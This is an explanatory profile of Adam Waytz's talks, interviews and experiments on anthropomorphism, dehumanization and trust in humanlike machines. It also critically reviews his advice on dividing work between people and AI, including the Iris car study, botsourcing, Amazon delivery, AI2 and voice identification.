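# Adam Waytz's talks and interviews on people, automation and AI

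## Who Adam Waytz is and where he has spoken about AI

Adam Waytz is a social psychologist at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management who studies how people think about other minds, including the minds they attribute to machines. He earned a bachelor's degree in psychology at Columbia University in 2003 and a doctorate at the University of Chicago in 2009, spent two years at Harvard as a postdoctoral fellow, and joined Kellogg in 2011. Since 2020 he has held the school's Morris and Alice Kaplan Chair in Ethics and Decision Management. His curriculum vitae also lists a visiting professorship in management and technology at Bocconi University for 2024–2025 (Waytz, 2024).

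Much of Waytz's work is unrelated to computers. He has written on whistleblowing, racial bias in judgments of pain and the culture of busyness in offices. But he has been interested in humanlike things that are not human from the start. The oldest of the 61 journal articles on his list, from 2007, is a theory of anthropomorphism that he wrote with Nicholas Epley and John Cacioppo. It won them the Theoretical Innovation Prize of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. He won the prize again in 2014, with Kurt Gray and Liane Young, for a paper arguing that mind perception is the essence of morality. In his short biography, Waytz describes himself as the first person to receive the prize twice.

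Waytz taught a seminar called "Mind Perception" in 2009 and began teaching leadership and ethics at Kellogg in 2012, but he did not add a course on AI until 2022. He has taught that course, "Leading AI: Organizations, Ethics, and Society", since then. Outside the university, he also speaks largely to business audiences. He lists engagements with KPMG, Price Waterhouse Cooper and Bain, a talk at Google in 2019, and consulting for Google on AI research in 2022. In 2011–2012 he was co-investigator on a $224,143 General Motors grant for work on "effective interaction with autonomous agents", shortly before he published an experiment on trust in a self-driving car. He does not list which studies the grant funded. These ties don't make his findings wrong, but a reader weighing his advice on trusting cars may want to know about them.

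### Minds seen and minds overlooked

Mind perception means judging that another being can think, intend or feel. Someone perceives a mind when they conclude that a dog standing by the door wants a walk, or that a silent colleague is annoyed. The term covers only the observer's judgment, so experiments on mind perception do not settle whether a robot really thinks.

Anthropomorphism means attributing humanlike mental capacities to something that is not human, as when a driver pleads with a cold engine to start. The titles of two of Waytz's early papers link it to loneliness (2008) and to unpredictability (2010). The second link fits common experience, such as swearing at a printer that jams at random.

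Dehumanization is the opposite mistake, in which we deny or overlook that other people think and feel as we do. An everyday example is a customer who talks on the phone and never looks up while the cashier packs the bags.

Waytz distinguished active from passive dehumanization on the podcast *Love in Action* in June 2020. According to the show notes, collected in the aggregator ivy.fm's listing *Podcast appearances and mentions of adam waytz*, active dehumanization is seeing another person or group as non-human, which is the rationale for slavery, genocide and ethnic cleansing. Passive dehumanization, again according to the notes, is merely failing to notice that other people are thinking, feeling beings, and is the more widespread of the two today. The distinction seems to predate the interview, since Waytz and Juliana Schroeder published an article in 2014 on dehumanization by commission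 and by omission.

Overlooking people is harder to measure than hating them, because the person who does it has nothing to report. In an undated video for the website Big Think, Waytz suggested brain scans as one way to address this. Brain regions he called the mentalizing network tend to be more active when people think about people than about objects, and when they play a game against a person than against a machine. These regions are often less active when someone looks at a homeless person, a person they believe to be addicted to drugs, or a member of another ethnic group. Waytz treats this activity as a measure of how fully the viewer is engaging with another mind, but the measure is indirect. He says the same regions respond to many things, so low activity alone cannot prove that the viewer sees somebody as less than human.

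### *The Power of Human* and the four trends

Waytz presented these ideas to general readers in *The Power of Human*, which W. W. Norton published in 2019. In it he argues that a shared sense of humanity is the main source of value and meaning in the world, according to Family Action Network's *The Power of Human* (2019), an announcement for a talk he gave in Winnetka, Illinois, that November. On this view, the ability to imagine other people's minds affects much that seems unrelated to it, from judging art to making sensible policy.

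Part of the case is that the presence of a human being changes how people feel and behave. In the Big Think video Waytz gave three examples:

- People in pain who hold a loved one's hand find the pain less unpleasant.
- Professional basketball teams whose players touch each other more, with handshakes and slaps on the back, cooperate better and play better.
- People value a scarf or a coffee mug more if they believe that somebody made it by hand, even when it is exactly the same object.

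The mug example is the most convincing of these because only the label changes. The basketball finding, as he describes it, is a correlation, and winning also gives teammates more reason to slap each other's backs.

He applies the same idea to jobs. In the show notes for a November 2019 interview, Curious Minds' *Adam Waytz on the Power of Human*, he recommends "getting people to think about the way their work impacts other people", so that they feel their work matters even as automation spreads. The *Love in Action* notes contain a stronger claim, that knowing one's work helps others increases an employee's engagement more than a pay raise does.

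The other part of Waytz's case is that people are losing sight of each other, which he attributes to four trends. The *Love in Action* notes on ivy.fm explain each one. Political polarization means that left and right agree less, mix less and describe each other in more dehumanizing terms. Social stratification leaves people of different classes with less in common, which often breeds animosity. As market relations spread, people deal with each other more as buyers and sellers and less as members of a community. Automation makes people rely on each other less, so they see each other less often.

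Automation belongs on that list because of the passive kind of dehumanization. It removes the occasion to think about strangers at all, while polarization can give people reasons to think badly of them. The Curious Minds notes include the example of an app that recommends a restaurant. The user doesn't think of the neighbor who might once have made the recommendation, but bears the neighbor no ill will.

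One weakness of this account is that the order of cause and effect differs between interviews. The *Love in Action* notes call the four trends "pillars" of dehumanization, which suggests that they support it. In the passage *Curious Minds* quotes, people first become less engaged with each other, and this "then manifests in" income inequality, polarization and the treatment of people as members of a market. Both could be true, with each reinforcing the other, but the show notes are too short to establish whether the difference reflects a feedback loop or just loose wording.

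His academic work from the same years is also more cautious. In 2018 he and Kurt Gray published "Does online technology make us more or less sociable?", subtitled a preliminary review and a call for research, which suggests that the question was still open. Yet a year later, according to the Curious Minds notes, he pointed to data that people interact "a whole lot less". More contact is not a simple cure either. The title of a 2012 paper by Waytz and Epley, "Social connection enables dehumanization", suggests that people who have their own circle may find outsiders easier to overlook. The claim that automation makes people overlook each other is plausible, but he makes it more firmly in the interviews than in his research.

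### The talks and interviews about machines

The only written record found for most of Waytz's appearances is a host's summary, which can attribute to a guest things he didn't say. WNYC's *Dr. Adam Waytz appears in the following* introduces a June 2014 program by saying, in the producers' words, that programmers are "injecting machines with consciousness and the power of thought". The longer show notes connect the self-aware robots with another guest, Hod Lipson of Cornell. Waytz was there to talk about his experiments on how people bond with robots, and about a friendly driverless car named Iris. WOMR's *The Power of Human*, a radio station's blurb for an interview about the book, advertises "purely human traits that no machine can duplicate". That is simpler than Waytz's own position, which includes handing some emotional work to machines.

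That advice comes from the one full transcript, Kellogg Insight's podcast episode *How You Should Divvy Up Work Between People and Machines*, in which Waytz gives managers three rules for dividing work. Even there, the host, Jessica Love, presents much of the argument from a script, and Waytz speaks a few sentences at a time. But he asks the question that frames the episode: "How do we optimally divide labor between humans and machines?"

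His slides for a workshop on national security at the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, are a better guide to how he organizes the subject. Waytz began the talk, *Humans and Machines*, with forecasts then in circulation. Frey and Osborne (2013) had estimated that 47 percent of jobs were at risk of automation within twenty years. Grace and colleagues (2017) gave even odds that AI would outperform humans at every task within 45 years and take over every human job within 120. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2017) estimated that each added robot eliminated 5.6 jobs. Below the forecasts he wrote "Psychological implications" and four question marks. He then discussed two problems, why people distrust machines and how to design human–machine partnerships so that people trust the machines more. At the end he raised a third, how automation affects attitudes toward other people,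 and cited his own finding that people who worry about automation tend to be more hostile to immigrants.

Kellogg Insight's list of his work, *Adam Waytz*, includes a 2016 podcast in which Waytz and his colleague Rima Touré-Tillery discussed how designers win trust by giving machines human features without making them so human that they become unsettling. Two Northwestern engineers then described robots that learn how far to trust people. In summer 2023, Waytz appeared on The Feedback Loop, a podcast from the technology education company Singularity. According to the notes for the episode, *Ethics & Minds in the Age of AI*, its theme is that blaming technology distracts from the people who use it. He made the same argument that year in an article with Moran Cerf.

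| Date | Appearance | Subject | Written record found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June 2014 | WNYC, "It's Time to Start Talking About Robot Morals" | Bonds between people and robots | Show notes only |
| 3 November 2016 | Kellogg Insight podcast, "You Had Me at 'Bleep Blorp'" | Human features and trust in machines | Show notes only |
| 2018 | National Academies workshop, Washington | Distrust of machines; human–machine partnerships | Slides by Waytz (undated; the year is from his CV) |
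| 11 November 2019 | Curious Minds | Declining contact between people; meaning at work | Show notes with short quotations |
| 4 December 2019 | Kellogg Insight podcast | Dividing work between people and machines | Full transcript |
| 31 July 2023 | The Feedback Loop (Singularity) | People as the source of problems blamed on technology | Show notes only |
| 7 September 2023 | *Leading Transformational Change*, in ivy.fm | Dehumanization at work; AI and how to measure an organization's ethics | Show notes only |

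The six audio episodes total a little over three hours, by the running times on ivy.fm, and the transcript covers eleven minutes of that. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so five of the seven appearances came before most people had held a conversation with a machine. The examples in the records from those years are cars, robots and software that sorts data. For the two later interviews, only the hosts' notes are available.

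Two of his better-known engagements add little about automation or AI. *Why do whistleblowers risk speaking out?* (2018), his talk at TEDMED, a conference on health and medicine, is about people who report wrongdoing. Robots and self-driving cars come up only in the speaker's biography. Waytz also spoke at Google in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 2019, but his CV describes the engagement only as "speaking", and searches turned up no recording or text. The CV also lists a 2018 workshop on the future of mobility at the University of Michigan and a 2019 conference on the psychology of technology. Both are likely places to talk about machines, but he gives no titles for his talks.

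Searches also turned up no interview on AI from 2024 to 2026, though one may exist that the podcast listings miss. His latest guest appearance in ivy.fm, from March 2026, is about the benefits of saying yes to requests, and the newest podcasts on his Kellogg Insight page are about climate policy. He has continued to publish on AI. He co-wrote a handbook chapter in *The psychology of social robots and artificial intelligence* (Gray, Yam and colleagues, 2025). With Monica Gamez-Djokic and Maryam Kouchaki, he has also found that people who see automation as a threat give more weight to creativity in their résumés and careers. The closest thing to a recent public statement is *The invisible shift*, an article by the Spanish business school Esade about his team's research. It quotes the researchers as suggesting that people may see creativity as "a kind of human signature in a digital world".

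## Experiments on trust in humanlike machines

Waytz's public advice on trusting machines is based mostly on two sets of experiments from 2014, one about a self-driving car and one about robots taking people's jobs. Both draw on his earlier theory of why people see minds in things.

### Why people see minds in machines

In *On seeing human*, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) trace anthropomorphism to people's knowledge of humans, their wish to predict and control, and their need for company.

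People know more about being human than about being anything else, so they apply that knowledge to other things, especially when something reminds them of a person. Eyes or a voice can be enough, as Epley explains in Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*. In a later chapter, *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*, Waytz calls the wish to predict and control "effectance motivation". When a printer jams at random, guessing what it wants at least gives someone a way to guess what it will do next. Epley and colleagues expected lonely people to anthropomorphize more because of their need for company.

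In *The Mind in the Machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley explain why seeing a mind in a machine should lead people to trust it. We assume that a being with a mind controls what it does, so a car that seems able to think should also seem better at driving. By trust, they mean confidence in a machine's competence, not in its kindness. One of their examples is a "warbot", which should seem more lethal if it appears able to plan.

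### The car called Iris

They tested the idea on 100 people, 52 of them women, with an average age of 26. Each participant sat in a driving simulator and drove one of three cars, assigned at random:

- a normal car
- a self-driving car that could control its own steering and speed
- the same self-driving car with a name (Iris), a gender (female) and a recorded human voice

The researchers tried to give people in the two self-driving cars the same information. In the nameless car, an experimenter followed a script that described the car's features, suggested when to use them and explained what was about to happen. The car named Iris delivered the same script through voice recordings, with changes where necessary.

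After a course of about six minutes, participants rated how smart the car was and how well it could sense its surroundings, anticipate events and plan a route. These four ratings measured how humanlike they considered the car's mind. Eight other questions covered trust, including how safe they would feel owning the car and how willing they were to give up control to it.

On the second course, another vehicle pulled out and hit them. The researchers had designed the crash to be clearly the other driver's fault and to be unavoidable, although one person in a normal car did avoid it. They reasoned that people who trust a car should stay calmer, so they compared each participant's heart rate in the twenty seconds after the collision with an earlier baseline. They also had 42 students watch the videos and rate how startled the participants looked. Participants also said how much they blamed the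 car, its designers and the company, and how severely each deserved punishment.

| Measure | Normal car | Self-driving car | Iris | Difference between the two self-driving cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanlike mind (0–10) | 2.63 | 5.86 | 7.30 | Significant (p = .002) |
| Overall trust | −0.52 | 0.09 | 0.41 | Significant (p = .02) |
| Trust, from the questionnaire | −0.60 | 0.18 | 0.41 | Not significant (p = .14) |
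| Trust, from heart rate and startle | −0.23 | −0.35 | 0.39 | Significant (p = .001) |
| Liking | −0.49 | 0.18 | 0.30 | Not significant (p = .55) |
| Blame for the crash | −0.60 | 0.47 | 0.11 | Significant (p = .03) |
| Time spent looking away | 0.1% | 2.8% | 2.7% | Not significant |

The scores for trust, liking and blame are standardized, so zero is roughly the average across all participants. Iris scored about half a standard deviation higher than the nameless self-driving car on overall trust, which is a moderate effect.

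That effect appeared mainly in heart rate and startle, which measure trust indirectly and correlated only weakly with each other (.28). When asked directly, people in the Iris group did not report significantly more trust than people in the nameless self-driving car. A voice might calm people after a crash without changing what they think of the car's driving.

Waytz and colleagues also ran a mediation analysis, a statistical test of whether one thing affects another through a third. It suggested that the type of car affected trust by changing how much of a mind the car seemed to have. But the analysis placed all three cars on a single scale, so the result partly reflects the much larger gap between the normal car and the other two.

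The study's acknowledgements list General Motors and Chicago's Booth School of Business as funders. They don't give an amount, but the General Motors funding is very likely the grant listed on Waytz's CV. A carmaker would care most about the result on blame, because the measure covered the company as well as the car.

### Robots for thinking jobs and feeling jobs

In *Botsourcing and Outsourcing*, Waytz and Norton (2014) studied jobs instead of driving, using "botsourcing" to mean giving human jobs to robots. They recruited all their participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In the first two experiments, the jobs at stake were the participants' own.

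In the first study, 103 workers rated how comfortable they would be with robots taking over two kinds of task on the site. On a 7-point scale, the average was 3.17 for "thinking" tasks and 2.57 for "feeling" tasks. In the second, 266 workers each considered only one kind, and the averages were 2.39 for thinking tasks and 1.75 for feeling tasks. Workers were less comfortable with losing the feeling tasks, but they weren't very comfortable with losing either kind.

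A third experiment, with 54 people, varied the descriptions of the same jobs. Some participants read that a heart surgeon's work was emotional and a math teacher's was analytical, while others read the reverse. Across six jobs, comfort with robot replacements averaged 4.01 when the description stressed thinking and 3.34 when it stressed feeling.

Waytz and Norton then tested whether a robot's looks mattered. They showed 153 people two robot faces, one with the wide eyes and small chin of a baby and one more mature. For jobs such as therapist or preschool teacher, 59 percent were more comfortable with the baby-faced robot. When 167 people compared another pair of robots, 86 percent chose the more emotional-looking one for such jobs. But 57 percent also found that robot the creepier of the two, a majority just short of statistical significance.

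Participants had to choose one of the two robots, so even someone who hated the idea of a robot therapist had to pick one. The results therefore show only which robot people mind less in a job that requires feeling. The authors also warn that Mechanical Turk workers have particular experience with technology, so other people may react differently.

The last experiments replaced the robots with foreign workers. American participants rated the average Chinese citizen as more robotic than the average Australian (4.05 against 1.74 out of 7), and preferred to send thinking jobs to China and feeling jobs to Australia. They made similar distinctions between Germans and Spaniards, and between the English and the Irish. These experiments are the part of the botsourcing research closest to Waytz's work on dehumanization, since participants were judging other people by how much they resembled machines.

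### From the laboratory to the public

Waytz presented these results to the public almost immediately, usually as advice on making machines more acceptable. Kellogg Insight headlined its March 2014 article "How to Stop Worrying and Love the Robot That Drives You to Work". In a Wall Street Journal article that June, *How to Make Robots Seem Less Creepy*, Waytz and Norton (2014) recommended designing robots with faces, voices, mimicry, empathy and some unpredictability.

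Unpredictability differs from the other features, but it fits the 2007 theory that people look for a mind in a thing when they can't tell what it will do. The article's evidence is a five-month study in which toddlers got on best with a robotic child-care assistant when its behavior varied. Waytz and Norton recommend unpredictability only for emotional jobs. Even in those jobs, making a robot behave erratically on purpose makes it harder to tell when it is failing.

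Jaffe (2014) quotes Waytz as saying "Simple cues will work" in *The Psychology Of Anthropomorphic Robots*, an article for Fast Company. In the same interview, Waytz said that people want a self-driving car to be intelligent "first and foremost", but also socially responsive and empathic.

Waytz's popular accounts of the Iris experiment claim more than the data support. In Slate in May 2014, he wrote that participants reported more trust in the humanlike car than in the purely autonomous one, although the questionnaire showed no significant difference. The error goes back to the research paper, whose discussion section makes the same claim. The Wall Street Journal article describes a study in which people "trusted and enjoyed" self-driving cars "far more" when the car had a voice. This seems to be the Iris study, in which the trust effect was moderate and people did not like either self-driving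 car significantly more than the other. The study also can't isolate the effect of the voice, because the car with a voice also had a name and a gender.

The point about liking came up again three years later in Kellogg Insight's *Take 5* (2017), where Waytz says, "Typically when you humanize technology, people tend to like it more." The writer illustrates this with Iris. The claim may be true of technology in general, but the Iris experiment is poor evidence for it.

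### The 2018 talk: four causes of distrust

At the National Academies workshop in 2018, Waytz made distrust itself the problem to solve. His slides and the written summary in the National Academies' *Trust* (2018) give four causes:

- Machines seem too focused on costs and benefits. In a study of the trolley problem by Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), about a quarter of people would push one person off a bridge to save five, and others distrusted those who would. Waytz argued that people see machines as the kind of agent that pushes.
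- People don't understand how algorithms work. Yeomans and colleagues (2017) found that people preferred a human to recommend jokes, although the algorithm picked funnier ones.
- People think algorithms can't learn. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people bet on human forecasters even after seeing an algorithm do better, which is the pattern known as algorithm aversion.
- People expect robots to be bad at social and emotional work, as in the botsourcing experiments.

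The trolley study is the weakest support here, because its participants were judging other people. The step from there to machines is Waytz's own.

Most of Waytz's remedies match the causes. People trusted the joke algorithm more when they were given a simple explanation of how it worked. They were also more willing to use a forecasting algorithm if they could adjust it slightly. Logg (2017) found that national security experts were especially reluctant to trust algorithms' forecasts of political events. Waytz took this to show a "potential need to reduce overconfidence", meaning the experts' confidence in themselves. Last, he suggested giving machines emotional features, such as a name, a voice or a humanlike face. He spent the rest of the talk on three ways to divide work between people and machines.

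In the joke and forecasting studies, the algorithm performed better than people, so anyone who came to trust it more was correcting a mistake. But a name and a voice could make a bad machine seem as trustworthy as a good one, because they have no connection to how well it performs. Waytz listed them alongside the other remedies without making that distinction.

### What he says about over-trust

Over-trust means relying on a machine more than its performance warrants. The Iris experiment raises this worry because the name, gender and voice made people calmer in a crash and less inclined to blame the car, even though the two self-driving cars had the same driving abilities. If people's trust in the nameless car was about right, their trust in Iris was too high.

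We can't tell from the experiment whether that happened. People may have trusted the nameless car too little, in which case Iris brought their trust closer to the right level. Neither car made a mistake that an attentive driver could have caught. The closest thing to a measure of complacency is the share of time participants spent looking away from the simulator. It was practically the same in both self-driving cars, but it was under 3 percent in each, so a difference would have been hard to detect.

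Waytz says almost nothing about the risk that people might trust machines too much. His Slate and Wall Street Journal articles, his quotes in Fast Company and *Take 5*, and the slides and written summary of the 2018 talk contain no warning about it. The closest he comes is a remark in Slate that the ease of seeing humanity in objects has "potentially consequential implications for ethical and legal judgments", but that is about who gets the blame. The psychologist David Dunning of the University of Michigan did raise the danger of trusting too much on the 2018 panel, but he was talking about gullibility toward people and misinformation.

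The producers' notes to WNYC's *It's Time to Start Talking About Robot Morals* (2014) say that people project human characteristics onto machines "for better or worse", but don't explain the worse. Kellogg Insight's *How humans and robots are learning to trust each other*, the notes to the 2016 podcast, mentions a danger of "over-humanization", but the danger is that the machine unsettles people, so a designer who avoids over-humanization ends up with a more trusted machine. Waytz may have said more on air.

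One reason for the silence may be that Waytz was describing reactions to automation without judging them. The magazine BizEd (2014) noted that he and his co-authors took no position on whether the spread of automation was good and said only that it was probably inevitable. His later academic work has the same emphasis. *The Psychology of Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, the manuscript of a handbook chapter he wrote with Gray, Yam and others, has a section offering five explanations for algorithm aversion, but its contents list has no heading for over-trust.

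### Does the finding hold for chatbots?

Talking cars were a novelty in 2014, but more than a billion people now use chatbots that converse fluently, so the link between humanlike design and trust matters more and is easier to test.

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test here. The researchers first had 1,100 people in ten countries chat for about four minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The system did not pretend to be human, yet 68 percent of participants rated it somewhat or completely humanlike and 75 percent rated it conscious. But when asked in an open question what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5 percent brought up consciousness. Participants more often mentioned the flow of the conversation (32 percent), whether the system understood their point of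 view (24 percent) and how fast it replied (23 percent). This fits Waytz's remark that simple cues are enough.

In a second experiment, they varied the chatbot's design for 2,400 people in six countries. The most humanlike version had a human name and emoji, wrote informally, varied its response speed and acted warm and empathetic. The least humanlike version had a robot emoji and a neutral, factual style. People rated the most humanlike version 0.39 points higher on a 5-point scale of humanlikeness. Within individual countries, the increase was significant in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not in Egypt, India or Japan.

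The researchers measured trust with survey questions and with a game in which participants could trust the chatbot with real money. Humanlike design raised trust in some groups but not in all, and they warn that a design that builds trust in one country may reduce it in another. Participants also did not find the humanlike chatbot significantly more intelligent or competent. That is a problem for the 2014 explanation, which was that people trust a machine that seems to have a mind because it seems more competent. It doesn't refute the Iris result, because even the plainest version of a modern chatbot talks, and the comparison car in 2014 did not.

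A survey of nearly 13,000 Americans also suggests that something other than perceived competence drives trust in AI. Lazzaro (2025), in *People increasingly view chatbots as if they were friends*, an article for Fortune, reports on research by Stanford's Social Media Lab and the coaching company BetterUp between May 2023 and August 2024. The researchers asked people for a metaphor to describe AI. Humanlike metaphors such as "friend" or "teacher" became 34 percent more common, and perceived warmth rose by 41 percent. Trust also rose, even though perceived competence fell by 8 percent. Angela Lee, one of the lead authors, warned that blind trust could lead to overreliance. Chatbots changed a great deal during this period, so the trend can't establish that seeming human caused the rise in trust.

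A smaller survey, *Chatbots as Social Companions* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2023), found a similar association among 82 users of the companion app Replika and 135 non-users. In both groups, people who saw the chatbot as more conscious and humanlike had more positive opinions of it. This is again a correlation, and people who already like a chatbot may be more inclined to see a mind in it.

None of these three studies measured over-trust. To measure it, researchers would have to give people a humanlike chatbot and a plain one that make the same mistakes, and count how many mistakes people accept from each.

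## Which work he would leave to people

Waytz gave the same three rules for dividing work in his 2018 talk at the National Academies and in the December 2019 Kellogg podcast. People should apply moral rules, machines should do dull and repetitive work, and machines should also take over some emotional labor, the work of showing empathy and managing one's own feelings on the job.

In 2018, Waytz offered the rules as a way to make people trust technology. On the later podcast, Kellogg Insight's host, Jessica Love, presented them mainly as a way to make employees happier and more motivated. His company cases provide little direct evidence that the rules do either.

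### Moral rules and Amazon's delivery map

Waytz would leave moral rules to people because machines weigh costs against benefits, and "oftentimes, utilitarian decisions miss other moral things that we care about", such as whether anyone suffered discrimination. He put it more strongly in 2018, when he described technology as incapable of implementing rules like "do no harm", according to the National Academies' *Learning from the Science of Cognition and Perception for Decision Making* (2018). But he doesn't want people to do the calculating. In an October 2019 interview, IndustryWeek's *Creating a Human-Friendly Workplace in an Age of Automation* (2019), he argued that people often welcome a machine's objectivity about costs and benefits but may trust a human more to consider who gets hurt.

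His main example is Amazon's free same-day delivery for members of Prime, its subscription service. Amazon offered it only in some ZIP codes. According to GeekWire, a spokesman said the company had first looked for a high concentration of Prime members. There was no evidence that Amazon considered race. But Bloomberg found in April 2016 that Black residents of Atlanta, Chicago, Dallas and Washington were about half as likely as white residents to live in an area with the service, according to MIT Technology Review (2016). In Boston, Amazon served virtually every neighborhood around Roxbury but not Roxbury itself, where about 59 percent of residents are Black.

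Within days, Boston's mayor announced that Amazon would cover the whole city (Fortune, 2016). Amazon then promised to reach underserved areas in all 27 cities where it offered the service, and to cover every ZIP code anywhere else it launched (Sottek, *Amazon working to address racial disparity in same-day delivery service*).

The case is good evidence that a formula can produce a racially skewed result without using race, but weaker evidence that people catch such problems. People at Amazon had chosen the criterion, and people at a news organization noticed the result. On the podcast, Love says that Amazon "brought in people to correct the discrimination", which leaves out the public pressure. According to the National Academies summary, Amazon discovered the bias itself, and the company had withheld Prime memberships, when in fact it had withheld same-day delivery. Waytz credits Bloomberg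 on his own slide, so the summary writer may have made the mistake.

Waytz sensibly recommends having someone ask, "Is anyone missing from our delivery routes?" Nobody at Amazon thought to ask this. Once someone does, a computer can answer the question faster than a person can. But Waytz has since expressed doubts about leaving people in charge of fairness.

His other example in 2018 was Google Translate, which translated a gender-neutral Turkish phrase as "he is a doctor". Google's own engineers changed the translation to "a doctor", but only after the software had been giving the public the biased answer.

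### Dull work and the MIT security platform

Waytz's second rule is to "let robotics do the dull rote stuff of sifting through data" and have people contribute their expertise. He connects this with keeping a human in the loop, meaning that a person checks or corrects a machine's output as it works. His example is AI2, a cyberattack detection system that researchers at MIT developed with the startup PatternEx.

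*AI 2*, by Veeramachaneni, Arnaldo and colleagues, describes a daily cycle. The system calculates 24 measures of each user's behavior, such as how much money the user spent or whether an address check failed. One model picks out the most unusual users, and a human analyst labels each one as normal or as a type of attack. A second model learns from those labels. From then on, each model supplies half of each day's alerts, and the analyst's new labels are used in the next round of training.

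On his slide, Waytz wrote that the platform can detect 85 percent of cyberattacks and "reduce false positives by 5%". The first figure is about right, but the second is a large understatement. The paper reports a fivefold reduction, from more than 22 percent to 4.4 percent:

| System, after twelve weeks | Alerts shown per day | Attacks detected | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With analysts' feedback | 200 | 86.8% | 4.4% |
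| Without feedback | 200 | 7.9% | Not stated separately |
| Without feedback | 1,000 | 73.7% | Over 22% |

The error probably comes from mixing up two correct statements. MIT CSAIL's announcement, *System predicts 85 percent of cyber-attacks using input from human experts*, says that false positives fell "by a factor of 5", while The Christian Science Monitor's *How this AI-human partnership takes cybersecurity to a new level* gives a false positive rate "as low as" 5 percent. The newspaper also quotes Veeramachaneni's estimate of 20–25 percent for a machine working alone, and this estimate appears on Waytz's slide.

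The system with feedback found more attacks while showing analysts one-fifth as many alerts, which is more impressive than its fivefold reduction in false positives. Almost all alerts are false when attacks are this rare, so showing fewer of them automatically reduces false positives.

The detection rate also depends heavily on the conditions. The 86.8 percent comes from the last week of a twelve-week simulation. In another test, with 100 alerts a day and no labeled attacks to start from, the system caught 143 of 318 attacks (45 percent) over the whole period, while the version without feedback caught 42 attacks. Waytz said on the podcast that learning from humans brings the machine "much closer to perfection". Feedback did improve detection in this test, but the system still missed more than half of the attacks.

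Veeramachaneni and colleagues compared their system only with a machine working alone, so their results don't show how well analysts would have done without the system. All but one of the researchers worked at PatternEx, which was selling it.

They also didn't measure whether analysts liked the work. Love says on the podcast that checking the machine's findings is much more engaging than sifting through thousands of emails. But checking findings could easily be dull too. At 100 alerts a day for twelve weeks, the analyst in that test would have checked 8,400 alerts and found 143 attacks, or about one in every 59 alerts.

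Waytz's example of work that isn't dull is call center work at the shoe retailer Zappos, which lets employees handle calls without a script. He says this gives them "some real agency". That is plausible, but he gives no figures on their satisfaction or turnover and doesn't compare Zappos with a call center that uses scripts. The IndustryWeek article adds that chatbots can follow scripts anyway. This described chatbots well in 2019, but today's can also improvise.

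### Do people and AI do better together?

The broadest test of the human-in-the-loop advice is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), in which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Combining them improved the result when people were better than the AI at the task and made it worse when the AI was better. The losses were in tasks that required a decision, while tasks that involved creating something showed more promise.

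Those experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023. AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks, so a person who can overrule it may now do harm more often. Letting people adjust an algorithm's forecasts, as Waytz suggested in 2018, may likewise make the forecasts less accurate.

AI2 avoids part of this problem because its analysts' labels on individual alerts also teach the system which unusual behavior is malicious. It couldn't learn this from the logs alone. Waytz's advice works best when people have information that the machine lacks. He comes close to saying this when he mentions people's "specific expertise", but he doesn't say what managers should do when the machine has more expertise than the person checking it.

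### Emotional labor, voice identification and Pepper

The third rule seems to conflict with the first, since many people would expect to keep emotional work for humans too. Waytz would give some of it to machines because managing other people's emotions wears employees out. When a bank makes callers prove who they are, he says, they are already annoyed by the time they ask their question, and they take it out on the employee. Software that recognizes a caller's voice removes the cause of the annoyance.

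His 2018 slides give three examples, including a Canadian financial firm that stopped asking identification questions and improved its call routing by 50 percent, and a European bank that shortened calls by 15 seconds. At the bank, 93 percent of clients rated the system 9 out of 10. Love repeats the 93 percent on the podcast as the share of callers who rated their call positively, but doesn't mention that the bank was using the system to identify "high-profile clients", who may not be typical callers.

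The third example is an unnamed Australian organization that receives 9 million calls a year. Waytz wrote that 75 percent of them require identification and that voice recognition cuts the average call by 40 seconds. If it saved 40 seconds on every call that requires identification, the total would be:

- 9,000,000 × 0.75 = 6,750,000 calls
- 6,750,000 × 40 seconds = 270,000,000 seconds, or 75,000 hours a year

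This is about as much as 40 full-time employees work in a year. The figures match those that the software company Nuance announced for the Australian Taxation Office after selling it the system. But according to Biometric Update's *Australian Taxation Office deploys Nuance voice authentication services in call center*, the office spent 75,000 hours in total on verifying callers. To save all of that time, the system would have to replace every identity check and take no time itself.

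The savings were much smaller at first. The 40–45 seconds applied to repeat callers, and the system completed about 584,000 verifications between September 2014 and mid-July 2015. At 40 seconds each, that is about 6,500 hours. By February 2018, Biometric Update was reporting 4.8 million verified interactions and an average saving of 48 seconds, which would make 64,000 hours over roughly three years. The number of calls is also uncertain, since Nuance, the vendor, puts it at about 8 million a year in its case study, *Australian Tax Office deploys voice biometrics*.

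These figures measure time, routing or customer satisfaction, but not whether employees felt less drained, which was Waytz's reason for using the software. A call center could use the saved time to give each employee more calls. Voice-cloning software has since made a voice weaker proof of identity.

The podcast's other example is Pepper, a short humanoid robot designed to read faces and respond to emotions. Love, not Waytz, says it could give hospital patients directions or answer questions about parking, so doctors and nurses could save their emotional energy. She offers no evidence that it had this effect.

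Pepper's maker stopped production in August 2020, eight months after the podcast, because unsold robots had piled up, according to Fortune (2021). The French developer, Aldebaran, had sold about 17,000 Peppers by the time it went into receivership in June 2025, according to The Robot Report's *Maxvision buys core robot assets of Aldebaran, including Nao and Pepper* (2025). The Chinese company Maxvision bought Aldebaran's core assets the next month for 900,000 euros, according to Yicai Global's *China's Maxvision Plans Toy Robot Line*. Products fail commercially for many reasons, so this doesn't refute the third rule, but Pepper is no longer a good example to support it.

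### Empathy, variety and leisure

In *Leisure Is Our Killer App* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2019), Waytz groups the skills that distinguish people from machines under two headings. "Sociability" is understanding other people's emotions and points of view. "Variability" is the capacity to manage change, which includes noticing outliers, multitasking and learning (quoted in Low, 2019, *The Reason Leisure Is Humanity's Killer App*).

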